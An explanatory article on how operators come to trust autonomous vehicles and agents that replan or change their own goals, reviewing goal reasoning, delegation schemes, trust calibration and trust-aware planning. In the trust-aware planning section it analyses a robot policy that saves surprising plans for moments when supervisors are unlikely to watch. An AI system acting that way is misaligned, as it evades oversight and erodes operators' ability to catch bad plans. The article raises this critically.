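# Operator trust in autonomous systems that change their own plans and goals

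## How a system changes its plan, and what it means to trust one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without step-by-step human control, such as an underwater vehicle, drone, mobile robot or software agent. The operator is the person who assigns the task and supervises the work, whether or not they can steer the system directly. The simplest systems follow a fixed script. Others can replan, which means choosing new steps towards the same goal when conditions change, and some can drop, replace or re-rank the goals themselves. Engineers, psychologists and AI researchers study how operators come to trust such systems, and whether that trust matches what the systems can do. It is harder to judge whether trust is warranted here than with a thermostat, because a departure from the plan may be a fault or may be what the operator would have wanted.

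For example, a research ship launches an underwater vehicle to map a rectangle of seabed. The vehicle is supposed to run back and forth in parallel lines and return to the launch point by late afternoon. Water blocks radio, and the acoustic links that replace it are slow, so the operator on the ship hears little or nothing for hours. Halfway through the survey, a cross-current starts to push the vehicle off its line.

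Some working vehicles have almost no freedom to change their plans. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes the controller that has guided Sentry, a deep-sea vehicle of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, through more than 700 dives. Expert operators write a list of commands, and the controller executes them in order. If the instruments detect a hydrothermal plume, the controller cannot use spare time to investigate it. Operators can predict such a vehicle reasonably well, but scientists have to budget for several exploratory dives where one adaptive dive might be enough.

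### Four responses to one surprise

Roberts, Vattam and colleagues work through almost the same case in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (2014). Their vehicle should stay within a band around its preferred track if possible, and must never leave a larger box. If it drifts out of the band or nears the edge of the box, it must choose how to respond.

The vehicle can adjust a setting by measuring how far the current has been pushing it and widening the band to match, so that later drift of the same size no longer counts as an event. It can repair the plan, for example by allowing more time for each line or switching to a steering behaviour that suits a strong current. It can replan, replacing the old steps with new ones that produce the same map, which makes sense if an obstacle lies across the remaining lines. Or it can change the goal by postponing the survey until the current slackens,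 or by abandoning it for another goal, such as getting home intact.

Each of these gives the software more freedom than the last, but the changes don't become correspondingly easier for the operator to notice. A wider band changes nothing that anyone on the ship would see, yet it may hide a worsening fault because drift no longer counts as a warning. A changed goal is easy to notice when the vehicle returns at noon without a map.

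### The goal reasoning cycle

Goal reasoning is the field of AI that studies systems that deliberate about and change their own goals. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) gives two conditions under which this ability is worth having. The operator must be out of reach at least some of the time, because otherwise the operator could choose the goal. And nobody can have written down the right goal for every possible situation, because otherwise the system could look it up.

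Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory put a goal reasoning program on a 19-kilogram survey vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle's orders were to reach a start point, survey a region and return to the launch point. During each run the team simulated another vessel passing nearby. This vessel always gave off engine noise and sometimes also sent out sonar pings, a sign that it was hunting for the survey vehicle. The program worked through the following cycle.

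1. Detect a mismatch. The planner produces a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ and, for each one, an expectation χ₁, …, χₙ of what the world should look like afterwards. The software compares sensor readings with the expectation, leaving some tolerance so that noisy sensors do not raise false alarms. Neither engine noise nor a ping matches anything in the list.
2. Explain it. The software searches for an event that would account for the mismatch. Engine noise points to another vessel within range, and a ping to a hostile one.
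3. Form candidate goals. A set of rules tests the situation, and any rule that fires yields a goal with a priority attached. Engine noise alone yields no new goal. A ping yields the goal of retreating to a safe point, with high priority.
4. Choose among the goals. The software ranks them and takes the highest, so the retreat displaces the survey.
5. Plan and act. The planner works out steps to the chosen goal, with fresh expectations, and the cycle begins again. Once the pings stop, the explanation no longer includes a hostile vessel and the vehicle resumes its survey.

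Aha also gives a compact notation from the AI researcher Michael Cox, β(s, g) → g′. The function β takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same as g. If it is, only the steps can change. Some designs first try to change only the steps. In software that Aha's group wrote for simulated air combat, certain mismatches make the program look for a new plan for the existing goal, and if it finds one, it forms no new goal.

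The Chesapeake vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and all six runs in the water. The test was easy because the other vessel did not exist, the water was calm, and the vehicle stayed at the surface or 75 centimetres below it. The designers had also written the rule that made the vehicle retreat when it detected a ping. Anyone who knew the rule and heard the ping could have predicted the change of goal, perhaps more easily than the exact route a planner would compute around an obstacle.

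### Delegation by skill, by rule and by goal

How far a system may go through these responses depends on what the operator has delegated. An operator who delegates by skill asks for a single practised behaviour, such as holding a line five metres above the bottom. The vehicle corrects for the current with its fins and does nothing else. An operator who delegates by rule adds prepared responses to foreseen conditions, such as surfacing when the battery falls below a third. An operator who delegates by goal specifies only the result, such as a full map of the rectangle, and leaves the steps to the software. Thierauf's new planner for Sentry worked this way at the end of a test dive in March 2025. An acoustic command replaced the current goal with being ready for recovery, and the planner produced the steps itself, including dropping weights and turning the thrusters.

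Each step up this ladder requires more trust because it adds ways to fail that the operator can't see. With a skill, the operator has to trust the steering. With a rule, the sensors must also recognise the right condition, and the rules must cover the situations that arise. With a goal, the software's criteria for a good route must match the operator's as well.

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, offer a finer scale. They named the eight levels of an older NASA scheme and applied them to uncrewed naval boats. Under "task delegation", the automation proposes tasks and the human picks one, but if the human takes too long, the automation carries out its own proposal. Under "play delegation", it selects from a stock of prepared manoeuvres, and the human has a limited time to veto. Under "goal delegation", it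 can generate new tasks and start on them, and the human can step in only afterwards. Under "mission delegation", the top level, the human states the mission and has no further say. The four naval experts who tried the interfaces preferred different levels for different stages of a decision.

These levels differ largely in the operator's power to veto, and an operator who is out of contact with the vehicle has none. Whatever level the designers intended, that operator can control the vehicle only through instructions given before launch, so the form of those instructions matters a great deal. In *Delegation Architectures* (2005), Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction and attaches a different duty to each.

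| Kind of instruction | Example for the survey vehicle | Duty of the subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Map this rectangle | Achieve it by any available means, or report failure |
| Plan | Run these twenty lines in this order | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report failure |
| Constraint | Stay out of the shipping lane | Avoid that state, or report failure |
| Stipulation | Pass over the wreck at some point | Include that step, or report failure |
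| Policy | Full coverage matters more than speed | Pick whatever scores best under the policy |

A vehicle ordered to map a rectangular area is free to detour around a fishing net, but one ordered to run twenty specific survey lines is not. If a net blocks one of those lines, the vehicle should report that it cannot comply, which is a problem when nobody can receive the report.

Miller returned to the subject in *Trust and Delegation* (2014), which argues that delegation marks out a space of acceptable behaviour. The supervisor in effect promises not to blame the subordinate for anything done inside that space, and can then judge the subordinate against it instead of guessing at its attitudes. The borders of the space are never complete, though, because an instruction that listed every constraint would be a computer program.

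### Trust, reliance and calibration

John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their definition is widely cited, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) builds its review around it. The survey operator is uncertain because the vehicle is out of sight, and vulnerable because losing it would be expensive. The operator trusts the vehicle if they still expect it to come back with the map. Kohn and colleagues point out that without uncertainty or risk, there is only certainty and control, not trust.

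A system's trustworthiness is how well it would actually serve the operator's goals. For the vehicle, one measure is the share of dives in currents like today's from which it would bring back a full map. Operators never see that number, so they form an estimate, called perceived trustworthiness, from the vehicle's past performance, how it works and what its makers intended it to do.

Reliance is what the operator does. Operators rely on the vehicle when they launch it with the planner switched on, or when they leave it alone after a brief acoustic message shows it 200 metres off its line. If they order it to the surface, they are refusing to rely on it.

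Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces the idea to the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to trust a machine as much as it deserves and use it accordingly. A well-calibrated survey operator might let the vehicle steer around obstacles on its own, which it does well, but forbid it to act on sonar contacts, which it often misreads. A good overall record is not enough because, as Cancro and colleagues observe, knowing that a system is right 99 times in 100 does not help a person tell whether this is the time it is wrong.

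Overtrust is more trust than the system merits. For example, a failing speed sensor, rather than the current, may send the vehicle off its line. The operator mistakes the odd track for a clever replan, does not intervene, and loses half the map. Cancro and colleagues call this a missed intervention. Undertrust is less trust than the system merits. It can lead to a bad intervention, as when the vehicle makes a sound detour around a net, but the operator sees only that it has left its line and aborts a survey that was going well.

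In practice it can be hard to tell these apart. On the same Sentry dive in March 2025, the new planner generated a survey path, and the team replaced it with a path from an earlier dive, for "predictability and safety". The team chose not to rely on the generated path, but it is unclear whether they undertrusted it, because the path never ran on that dive and a team can be cautious on a first deployment while still trusting the path a good deal.

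### What the measures capture and what they miss

Researchers cannot observe trust directly because it is an attitude, so they most often infer it from questionnaires. These can cover both trust and perceived trustworthiness, but they tend to blur the two. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, add that many also mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about willingness to depend on the system. Questionnaires given after a session may also miss changes from moment to moment. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two scales this way, one on how much of the time the robot was reliable and the other on such things as whether its movements made people uneasy. An operator who was frightened at noon but relaxed when the survey vehicle surfaced at four would probably report mostly relief at five.

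Interventions are easier to count than trust is to measure, but they are an imperfect guide to it. Trust and reliance generally rise together, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, though workload, risk and the environment also affect what people do. A busy operator may leave the vehicle alone because they have no time to check it. The problem is worse at sea, where an operator who cannot intervene looks the same as one who sees no need to. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that behaviour may give no evidence of trust when there is no interaction.

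Attention is an indirect sign of trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that people usually respond faster on a second task when they trust the system that handles the first. Stites and colleagues cite an automated-parking experiment that used eye tracking, in which people spent more time watching the system they reported trusting less. Neither measure can establish that trust caused the difference, because the second task may have been easy and a silent vehicle offers little to watch.

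Physiological signals can be measured without interrupting the work. Lower skin conductance tends to go with higher trust. Heart rate is harder to interpret because it also changes with stress and workload, and Stites and colleagues point to a study of a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, behaviour and questionnaires agreed poorly. In their own experiment, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, participants watched a simulated algorithm do a simple visual task with 90 or 60 per cent accuracy while electrodes recorded their brain responses to its mistakes. One late response was larger when the more accurate algorithm erred. In one of the 60 per cent conditions, however, people who reported more trust showed a smaller response, so it cannot yet be used to measure trust. The participants also did not have to make decisions based on the algorithm's output, so the vulnerability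 in Lee and See's definition of trust was largely missing.

### The deficit of trust

Johnson, Patrón and Lane (2007) argue in *The importance of trust between operator and AUV* that an underwater vehicle that can modify its own plan may not behave in an "observably deterministic" fashion, so a deficit of trust may arise between it and the operator. A vehicle can be deterministic without appearing so to its operator. The Chesapeake program followed fixed rules, so the same ping in the same situation should send the vehicle to the same safe point, but an operator who had not heard the ping would see only a vehicle abandoning its survey. Whether the resulting lack of trust is a mistake depends on the vehicle, since low trust in a poor planner is well calibrated.

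Johnson and colleagues proposed presenting the mission to users in natural language and with graphics borrowed from computer games, so that they could check the plan and the system's competence before a real vehicle ran it. This check covers nearly everything a scripted vehicle will do, but only the first plan of a vehicle that replans. An hour into the dive, such a vehicle may be following steps that no one on the ship has seen, so the operator who approves the launch is in effect approving how the software makes plans.

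## Why losing predictability strains trust, and when it should

Operators rely on predictability to plan their own work, such as where to hold the ship and when to have the recovery crew on deck. They also rely on it to notice faults, because a scripted vehicle that is not where it should be may well have broken. A vehicle that revises its plan makes both harder, so operators have some reason to feel uneasy about it.

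A predictable system is not necessarily trustworthy. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees keep quiet because they can predict the punishment.

Predictability matters a good deal to people who work with machines. Lee and See report in *Trust in automation* that small faults with unpredictable results damaged trust more than large faults of constant size. Operators can correct for a constant error, for example by subtracting ten degrees from a compass that always reads ten degrees high. People also kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A vehicle that replans has no constant error to correct for, so its operator needs other grounds for trust.

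### What else trust can rest on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

When the survey vehicle replans around an obstacle, its purpose stays the same, but its performance becomes harder to judge during the dive because the operator can no longer compare its track with the plan. Understanding its process therefore matters more. An operator who knows that the planner looks for the shortest route that keeps 20 metres from any obstacle can tell whether a detour looks right.

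If the vehicle drops the survey and retreats, its record of making good maps is little help in judging that decision. The process the operator has to judge now includes the rules that rank one goal above another. Purpose is also in doubt, since the operator has to ask whether the designers meant the vehicle to make this choice. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, which the operator may know only from a manual. They review experiments by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which a written description of the automation's purpose was enough to give operators a high initial level of trust based on purpose. A description can therefore raise trust before anyone has checked that it is accurate.

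Mayer and his co-authors, writing about people in organisations, trace trust to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Replanning mostly draws on abilities the vehicle has already shown, while a new goal may require ones it has not shown.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the other party finds acceptable. This applies fairly well to machines if "principles" means priorities and constraints. A vehicle that always ranks its own survival above the data is consistent, and the operator can accept or reject that ranking. Benevolence, the wish to do good to the person who trusts you, applies poorly. The nearest equivalent is probably whether the goals a vehicle may adopt are the operator's or those of someone else, such as an owner who cares more about the hardware than the map.

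Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) use a similar set of three factors to build a "ladder of trust". Members of a mixed team of people and machines rate each other on capability, predictability and integrity, and move each other up or down the ladder during the mission. Integrity here includes whether an agent pursues the team's goals or its own. If the agent best suited to a job has a low rating, the team may prefer the next best.

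They tried the idea in a simulated maze with four software agents. Red squares hold tokens for the agent whose role is to collect them but act as traps for the others, so moving towards one can be sensible or a mistake, depending on the agent. The combined trust score rose and fell during the runs, in line with the ladder's assumption. But no human operators took part, and the researchers assigned the capability scores themselves. A combined score also hides the distinction that matters most here, between a sound but surprising detour and a real loss of ability, because both could lower it by the same amount.

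Another theory, by Hoff and Bashir, divides trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the context and the operator's state of mind. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues use this theory in their work on spacecraft, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022).

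An operator who has seen a system make fifty sound detours can apply that learned trust to the next one, but has much less to go on when the system first changes its goal. Lee and See note that a person's predisposition matters most in ambiguous situations, so operators with the same experience may disagree more about an unexplained retreat than about another detour. The situation matters too, since a busy operator may not challenge a poor replan. Hobbs and colleagues describe a tendency to assume at first that automation is perfect, and to lose trust quickly after any error.

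These theories concern the operator's judgement. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) instead describe what joint work requires. They argue that teammates must be able to observe each other's status and intentions, predict each other's actions and redirect each other when priorities change. They also warn that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable.

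A vehicle that replans can meet these demands by announcing its new steps early enough for others to adjust or object. For a change of goal, Klein and colleagues want the agent to negotiate by making its current and potential goals known so that the right people can help choose, but a vehicle out of contact can't do this. They also describe a more modest signal, the hazard lights that a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on to warn others that the car will not behave as usual. The lights don't show the route, but they stop other drivers from relying on a prediction that no longer holds. A short acoustic message that the survey is over could do the same for the ship.

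### Can predictable ends replace predictable means?

Lee and See observe that trust lets people replace fixed procedures with expectations about goals and abilities. On this view, the survey operator doesn't need to know the route as long as they can count on getting the map.

This is largely right for replanning, because the new steps serve the old goal and the vehicle's track record still applies. A fixed plan may also be worth less than it seems. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* describes automated systems as brittle, meaning that they are rigid and, when overloaded, tend to break down suddenly and often without warning. The operator of a scripted vehicle can predict the commands it will follow in a strong current, but not whether it will bring back a usable map. A good planner could make that outcome easier to predict, even if it made the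 route harder to predict.

The argument has limits even here. The operator doesn't get the map until the end of the dive and until then can judge the vehicle only by its movements, much like people in laboratory experiments who watched a robot leave its route. Other people may also need to know how the vehicle does its job. The crew of a second vessel working nearby, for example, care where it is regardless of the map it produces. The vehicle can also produce the map by a route that breaks a rule the operator never thought to state.

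The argument from the vehicle's record is much weaker when the goal changes, because the vehicle earned that record under other goals. Suppose it has brought back full maps from 48 of 50 surveys. Those 48 dives are good evidence that it can map, but poor evidence that it will stop mapping when it should, since it mapped to the end in all of them. The cases missing from its record are also likely to be unusual, because unusual events prompt changes of goal.

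Operators may not make this allowance. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model reliance as a product of memory. Each memory records the cues a person saw, the choice they made and the outcome. In a new situation, the model combines the remembered outcomes into an expected value, giving more weight to memories that are more recent, more frequent and closer to the present cues. The simulated operator relies on the automation if that value is high enough, in particular if it is higher than the expected value of the alternatives.

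An operator facing an unfamiliar goal change would remember few similar cases, so memories of ordinary surveys might dominate the blend. If so, a good mapping record would lead the operator to trust the vehicle with a kind of decision it has hardly ever made. This is an extrapolation, because Lebiere and colleagues fitted their model to a visual search task in which the goal never changed. People in that task chose between an instant automated cue that was right 70 per cent of the time and a human commander who was always right but took five seconds.

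Someone who wants a system's goals to be predictable could argue that a change of goal is often replanning for a higher goal. The Chesapeake Bay vehicle's survey and its retreat from a sonar ping both serve the goal of learning about the seabed without losing the vehicle. An operator who knows the higher goals and how the software ranks them can still predict what it is ultimately trying to achieve. This argument works for the Chesapeake Bay vehicle, whose designers wrote the rule that made it retreat. It works less well for software that forms goals nobody listed, or weighs goals in ways the operator has not seen. Higher goals also rule out fewer actions. "Collect data and stay safe" may hold for every dive, but it is compatible with almost anything the vehicle might do.

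A better remedy is to build a record of the system's choices. Hobbs and colleagues describe an approach in which the software decides what to do but does not act, so operators can check its decisions safely. Operators of AEGIS, a space system that plans science observations, let it do more and more of the planning before they allowed it to perform the observations. A survey vehicle could similarly follow its script while logging each point where it would have changed the goal. After enough dives, its operators would have evidence about both its decisions and its mapping.

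The same paper sets out a nine-level scale for how far trust in a system has progressed. At level one, the designer finds the expected performance acceptable. By level five, an operator finds the system acceptable and understandable in simulation. Level nine requires the whole community of operators to accept and understand it across many conditions, including some known to cause errors. A record of smooth surveys lacks those difficult conditions. But a whole community could also trust a system too much, so Hobbs and colleagues plot trust against a separate scale of technical readiness and treat high trust in an immature system as overconfidence.

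### How much a deviation should worry the operator

Predictability makes faults easier to spot. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose that a fault is present on 2 per cent of dives and causes a deviation on half of those dives. A healthy scripted vehicle deviates on 1 per cent of dives, perhaps because a current pushes it off course. A healthy vehicle with an adaptive planner deviates on 30 per cent, because it keeps finding better routes.

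By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault F given a deviation D is

P(F | D) = P(D | F) P(F) / [P(D | F) P(F) + P(D | healthy) P(healthy)].

For the scripted vehicle, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0098), or about 51 per cent. For the adaptive one, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.294), or about 3 per cent. The same calculation for 10,000 dives looks like this:

| | Scripted vehicle | Adaptive vehicle |
|---|---|---|
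| Faulty dives with a deviation | 100 | 100 |
| Healthy dives with a deviation | 98 | 2,940 |
| Chance that a deviation means a fault | 51% | 3% |
| Deviations to investigate for each fault found | 2 | 30 |

An operator used to scripted vehicles badly undertrusts the adaptive one if they treat its every deviation as a probable breakdown. A deviation should raise their estimate of the probability of a fault only from 2 per cent to about 3. Still, deviations are now a much weaker sign of a fault. The adaptive vehicle has exactly as many faults as a scripted one, and they cause just as many deviations, but those deviations are hidden among thousands of harmless ones. The operator can either investigate 30 deviations for every fault or ignore them all and miss 100 faults.

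People miss such signs even on vessels that are supposed to hold a set course. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A crew used to an autopilot that often chose its own route would have had even less reason to question the drift.

A deviation can regain some of its value as a warning if the operator knows when a healthy planner deviates. Suppose ours does so only for strong currents and obstacles, apart from a residual 1 per cent. If the ship's instruments show slack water and a clear seabed, a healthy planner's deviation rate falls from 30 per cent to 1, and the chance that a deviation means a fault returns to about 51 per cent. The operator still can't predict the route, but they know which conditions should change it, so a change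 without those conditions is suspicious.

### When a justification should raise trust

A planner that is working properly can still make a bad plan, so the operator also has to judge whether a change is sound, and system feedback might help. In another illustrative case, 80 per cent of plan changes are sound, and the software can attach a justification to any change, such as "strong current on line nine".

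Suppose 80 per cent of an autonomous system's changes to its plans and goals are sound, and it issues a justification for 95 per cent of the sound changes and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 changes, 76 sound and 18 unsound ones come with a justification. Receiving a justification should therefore raise an operator's confidence that a change is sound only from 80 per cent to about 81 per cent (76/94).

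Now suppose that the software gives a justification for 90 per cent of sound changes but only 20 per cent of unsound ones, perhaps because it must first confirm the current with a separate sensor. Then 72 sound changes and 4 unsound ones come with a justification, so confidence in a change that has one should rise to 72/76, or about 95 per cent. A missing justification is also informative. Only 8 of the 24 changes without one are sound, so confidence in those should fall to a third.

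The wording could be identical in both cases. The operator needs to know how much less often the software justifies a bad change than a good one, and learning this requires testing because a single message cannot show it, however clear it is. Lebiere and colleagues make the related point that an interface showing an automated aid's likely reliability can itself cause miscalibrated trust if the aid's performance changes and the display does not.

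The right level of confidence also depends on what share of goal changes are sound to begin with. If that share is 50 per cent rather than 80, the better justification should raise confidence to about 82 per cent instead of 95. For a new kind of goal change, the share may be unknown, and operators can't learn it from the justification.

### Trust against a moving threshold

IMPACTS homeostasis, a formal model that researchers have applied in a flight test, describes when an operator will step in. It compares the operator's trust at time t, T(t), with a threshold, θ(t), that also changes over time. The operator intervenes when T(t) is below θ(t) and otherwise leaves the system alone.

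The threshold can naturally be read as the amount of trust the situation requires. For example, an operator's trust might be 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the vehicle works in open water, where the threshold is 0.5. An odd detour lowers trust to 0.6, which is still above the threshold, so the operator does nothing. Then a cargo ship approaches, the threshold rises to 0.65, and the operator orders the vehicle to the surface. The vehicle has done nothing new since the detour, so someone who looked only at its behaviour would find the intervention hard to explain.

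Older findings are consistent with this. Lee and See describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which operators tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low. Self-confidence worked like a threshold that trust had to exceed before operators favoured the automation. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one, presumably because drivers who knew the city had a better alternative. The survey operator's alternative is to abort the dive, which is expensive, so they may tolerate a lot before doing so.

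Trust and the threshold can also move at different speeds. Lee and Moray found that trust has inertia: a fault has its largest effect at once, and a residual effect that fades over time. A simple equation with that kind of inertia is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ,

where T* is the level that current performance would support and τ sets how slowly trust catches up. If τ is five dives, then 37 per cent of the gap remains after five dives. The threshold can jump as soon as a ship appears. An operator may therefore judge a new danger by a level of trust that belongs to last month's software.

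The main weakness of the threshold model is that researchers who infer the threshold from interventions can explain any intervention by supposing that the threshold had risen. To avoid this, they have to measure the threshold separately, or at least say in advance what will move it. Operators also step in for other reasons. Lee and See note that some accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

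A single trust value is also too coarse for a system that changes its goals. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. An operator might trust a vehicle's steering completely but have little trust in its choice of goals, so the model would need a separate T and θ for each.

Finally, balance does not guarantee that trust is well calibrated. An operator with too much trust and too low a threshold will be content to wait even as the vehicle heads toward rocks. The model may predict this correctly, but that does not show that the operator was right to wait.

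### Planning for the operator's trust

Trust-aware planning gives the problem to the machine. The system estimates what its supervisor expects and how much the supervisor trusts it, and uses both when it chooses a plan. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, build on a quantity called explicability, which measures how close a plan π comes to the plan π^E that the human expects:

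EX(π) = −δ(π^E, π).

Here δ is a distance between the plans, often a difference in plan cost. A score of zero means the robot does exactly what the human expected, and lower scores mean greater surprise. One of their examples is a Mars rover that can carry several kinds of sample at once. The astronaut in charge believes it must empty its store before taking another. The rover can follow the longer plan the astronaut expects, take the shorter one and cause surprise, or explain its storage capacity and then take the shorter one.

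The robot makes this choice for a series of tasks. At trust level i, the supervisor watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. If the robot follows the expected plan, trust goes up one level. If it follows a surprising plan, there are three possibilities:

- Trust rises with probability 1 − ω(i), because nobody watched and the task got done.
- Trust stays the same with probability ω(i) × P(EX), where P(EX) is larger for less surprising plans.
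- Trust falls with probability ω(i) × (1 − P(EX)).

A supervisor who sees a surprising plan may also stop it, which wastes the work done so far. The software looks for the policy with the best expected result over the whole series. In most of the settings that Zahedi and Sreedharan tried, the robot should build trust by following the expected plan at the two lower trust levels, then switch to its own most efficient plan at the two higher ones.

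In a test of the trust-aware policy, 79 participants, nearly all students, supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could either watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or label images for extra points. Their map differed from the robot's, so the robot's best route often seemed to pass through an obstacle. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 under the trust-aware policy, 0.55 when the robot chose at random between the expected plan and the lowest-cost plan, and 0.39 when it always chose the lowest-cost plan. A robot that always followed the expected plan gained trust at least as well, but its average total cost was 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

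Nearly all of this saving must come from one of the four maps, where the expected route cost the robot 500 and its own route cost 19. No expected route on the other three maps cost more than 17. Zahedi and Sreedharan also excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, judging that they had seen too little of its behaviour. Under the model, those are the people who trusted the robot most, so the study provides little evidence about the participants most at risk of overtrust.

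The method creates that risk because the robot learns to save its surprising plans for when people are least likely to be watching. From the monitoring data, Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated that people watch in about 72 per cent of rounds at the lowest trust level and 23 per cent at the highest. A surprising plan that nobody sees raises trust, or keeps it at the maximum, and the equations don't account for whether the plan was wise. This does no harm in the experiment because the robot's map is always correct. A robot with an undetected error in its map would follow the same policy. It would earn trust on tasks where it did as people expected, then use that trust on tasks where its plans were bad.

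Zahedi and Sreedharan's model assumes that the robot understands the task correctly. They suggest that a robot unsure of its understanding should face a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, which could stop it from seeking complete trust when that isn't warranted. But the penalty works only if the robot can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be wrong. An overconfident robot would still seek too much trust.

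Goal changes fit the method poorly. Zahedi and Sreedharan allow the human and the robot to have different goals in mind, but they also give infinite cost to any plan that fails to reach the goal. If the operator still expects a survey, a retreat would therefore get the worst possible explicability score, however sensible it was. An explanation that reached the ship could fix this by updating the operator's idea of the goal. Without contact, nobody is watching, and the equations let trust rise as though the task had succeeded. They do not cover how the operator decides, after the vehicle surfaces safely with half a map, whether it was right to turn back.

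## Instructions the operator never stated

The survey vehicle plans from what the operator told it, which leaves a lot out. "Implicit instruction" can mean a wish the operator holds but has never put into words, often because it seemed too obvious to mention, such as not surfacing under another ship. It can also mean a wish the software infers from the operator's corrections, interruptions or silence, for example by treating an aborted run as a complaint about speed. The software may fail to infer a limit the operator holds, or infer one that no operator holds.

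### Orders that carry a purpose

In mission command, also called intent-based command, a military commander states the purpose of an order and leaves the means to subordinates, who can then act sensibly when the order no longer fits the situation. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, suggest that machines that reason about goals could work the same way. The operator would express an intent and the machine would return a plan for meeting it. One person could then supervise more machines than if they had to take part in every decision.

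A human subordinate fills the gaps in an order with training and common sense. A planner has only a goal g, a set of stated limits L and a measure of cost, and it looks for

π* = the cheapest plan π that achieves g and satisfies L.

That expression does not include the operator's unstated limits. Suppose a marine reserve lies between the survey area and the launch point. Crossing it takes two hours and going round takes three. The operator would never send a vehicle through it, but didn't say so because the planned route home stayed well clear. Then a strong current drains the battery, the vehicle replans, and the quickest way home now crosses the reserve. The operator checked the first plan before launch, but that check could not reveal the missing limit because the limit didn't affect that plan.

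A better planner can make this problem worse, because a thorough search will find the route across the reserve whenever it saves an hour, while a planner that considers only a few standard routes may never find it. Telling the planner the purpose of the survey doesn't help much either, since a vehicle that crosses the reserve still produces the map. Knowing the purpose helps a system choose among goals but gives it little information about which methods are off limits.

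Baxter and Richards address both needs in their work on teams of uncrewed aircraft by describing goals at several levels of abstraction and setting explicit limits on the authority that the operator delegates. A search team's goals might range from finding a missing boat, to searching one sector, to flying one aircraft to a point. If fog closes the sector, software that has the higher goal can pick another sector instead of circling in the fog. A limit such as "aircraft may swap sectors but may not cross the border" defines that freedom for both the operator and the software.

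### What Mars teams want, and when they find out

Intent-based command assumes that somebody has a clear intent before the work starts. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, found that the people who run Mars rovers often don't have one. The researchers wanted to know how operators explain their intentions to one another, because a more autonomous rover would need the same information. They interviewed ten people from the Curiosity and Perseverance missions for 45 to 90 minutes each. Nine worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and seven were veterans of Mars missions. The researchers transcribed the interviews, coded extracts from them and kept the patterns that recurred across several interviewees.

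Rover teams plan in stages. A strategic plan sets milestones for the next two or three months, a long-term plan covers three to five Martian days, and a tactical plan fixes every activity for the next cycle, often a single day. Scientists argue for the observations they want, and engineers run simulations to see how many the rover can fit in. The team then sends the rover a fully specified plan, and under normal conditions the rover barely departs from it.

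Go-betweens do much of the work of turning wishes into that plan. About 40 per cent of the coded quotations concerned people who help scientists and engineers understand each other, for example by explaining why a scientist wants a particular picture. Another 31 per cent concerned people who keep discussions focused on priorities and deadlines, and 28 per cent concerned people who keep colleagues up to date as staff rotate. The missions created roles for this work only months after operations began, once the need became clear.

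Scientists' planning intent proved hard to elicit because much of it did not exist yet. They start with rough estimates of what they could observe and what resources they will have. As data arrive, they compare possible plans, bargain with colleagues and gradually discover what they want most. Even willing scientists could therefore give only an incomplete account of their intent at the start. Chan and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption in automated planning research that people can formulate their intent perfectly in advance.

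Delegation makes instructions harder to state, because operators have to say what they would want in conditions they cannot see. Just five uncertain conditions, such as battery charge and the state of the ground, give 243 combinations if each has three levels.

The study is small, draws almost entirely on one laboratory, and covers only people instructing people. It did not test how badly a rover would behave if it acted on half-formed intent. Its practical advice is still reasonable, which is to design systems so that intent can emerge over several rounds of discussion. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, designed tools with a similar aim. The tools help operators and scientists convey their intent to a spacecraft and later reconstruct its decisions, and the team tried mock-ups of them in a user study.

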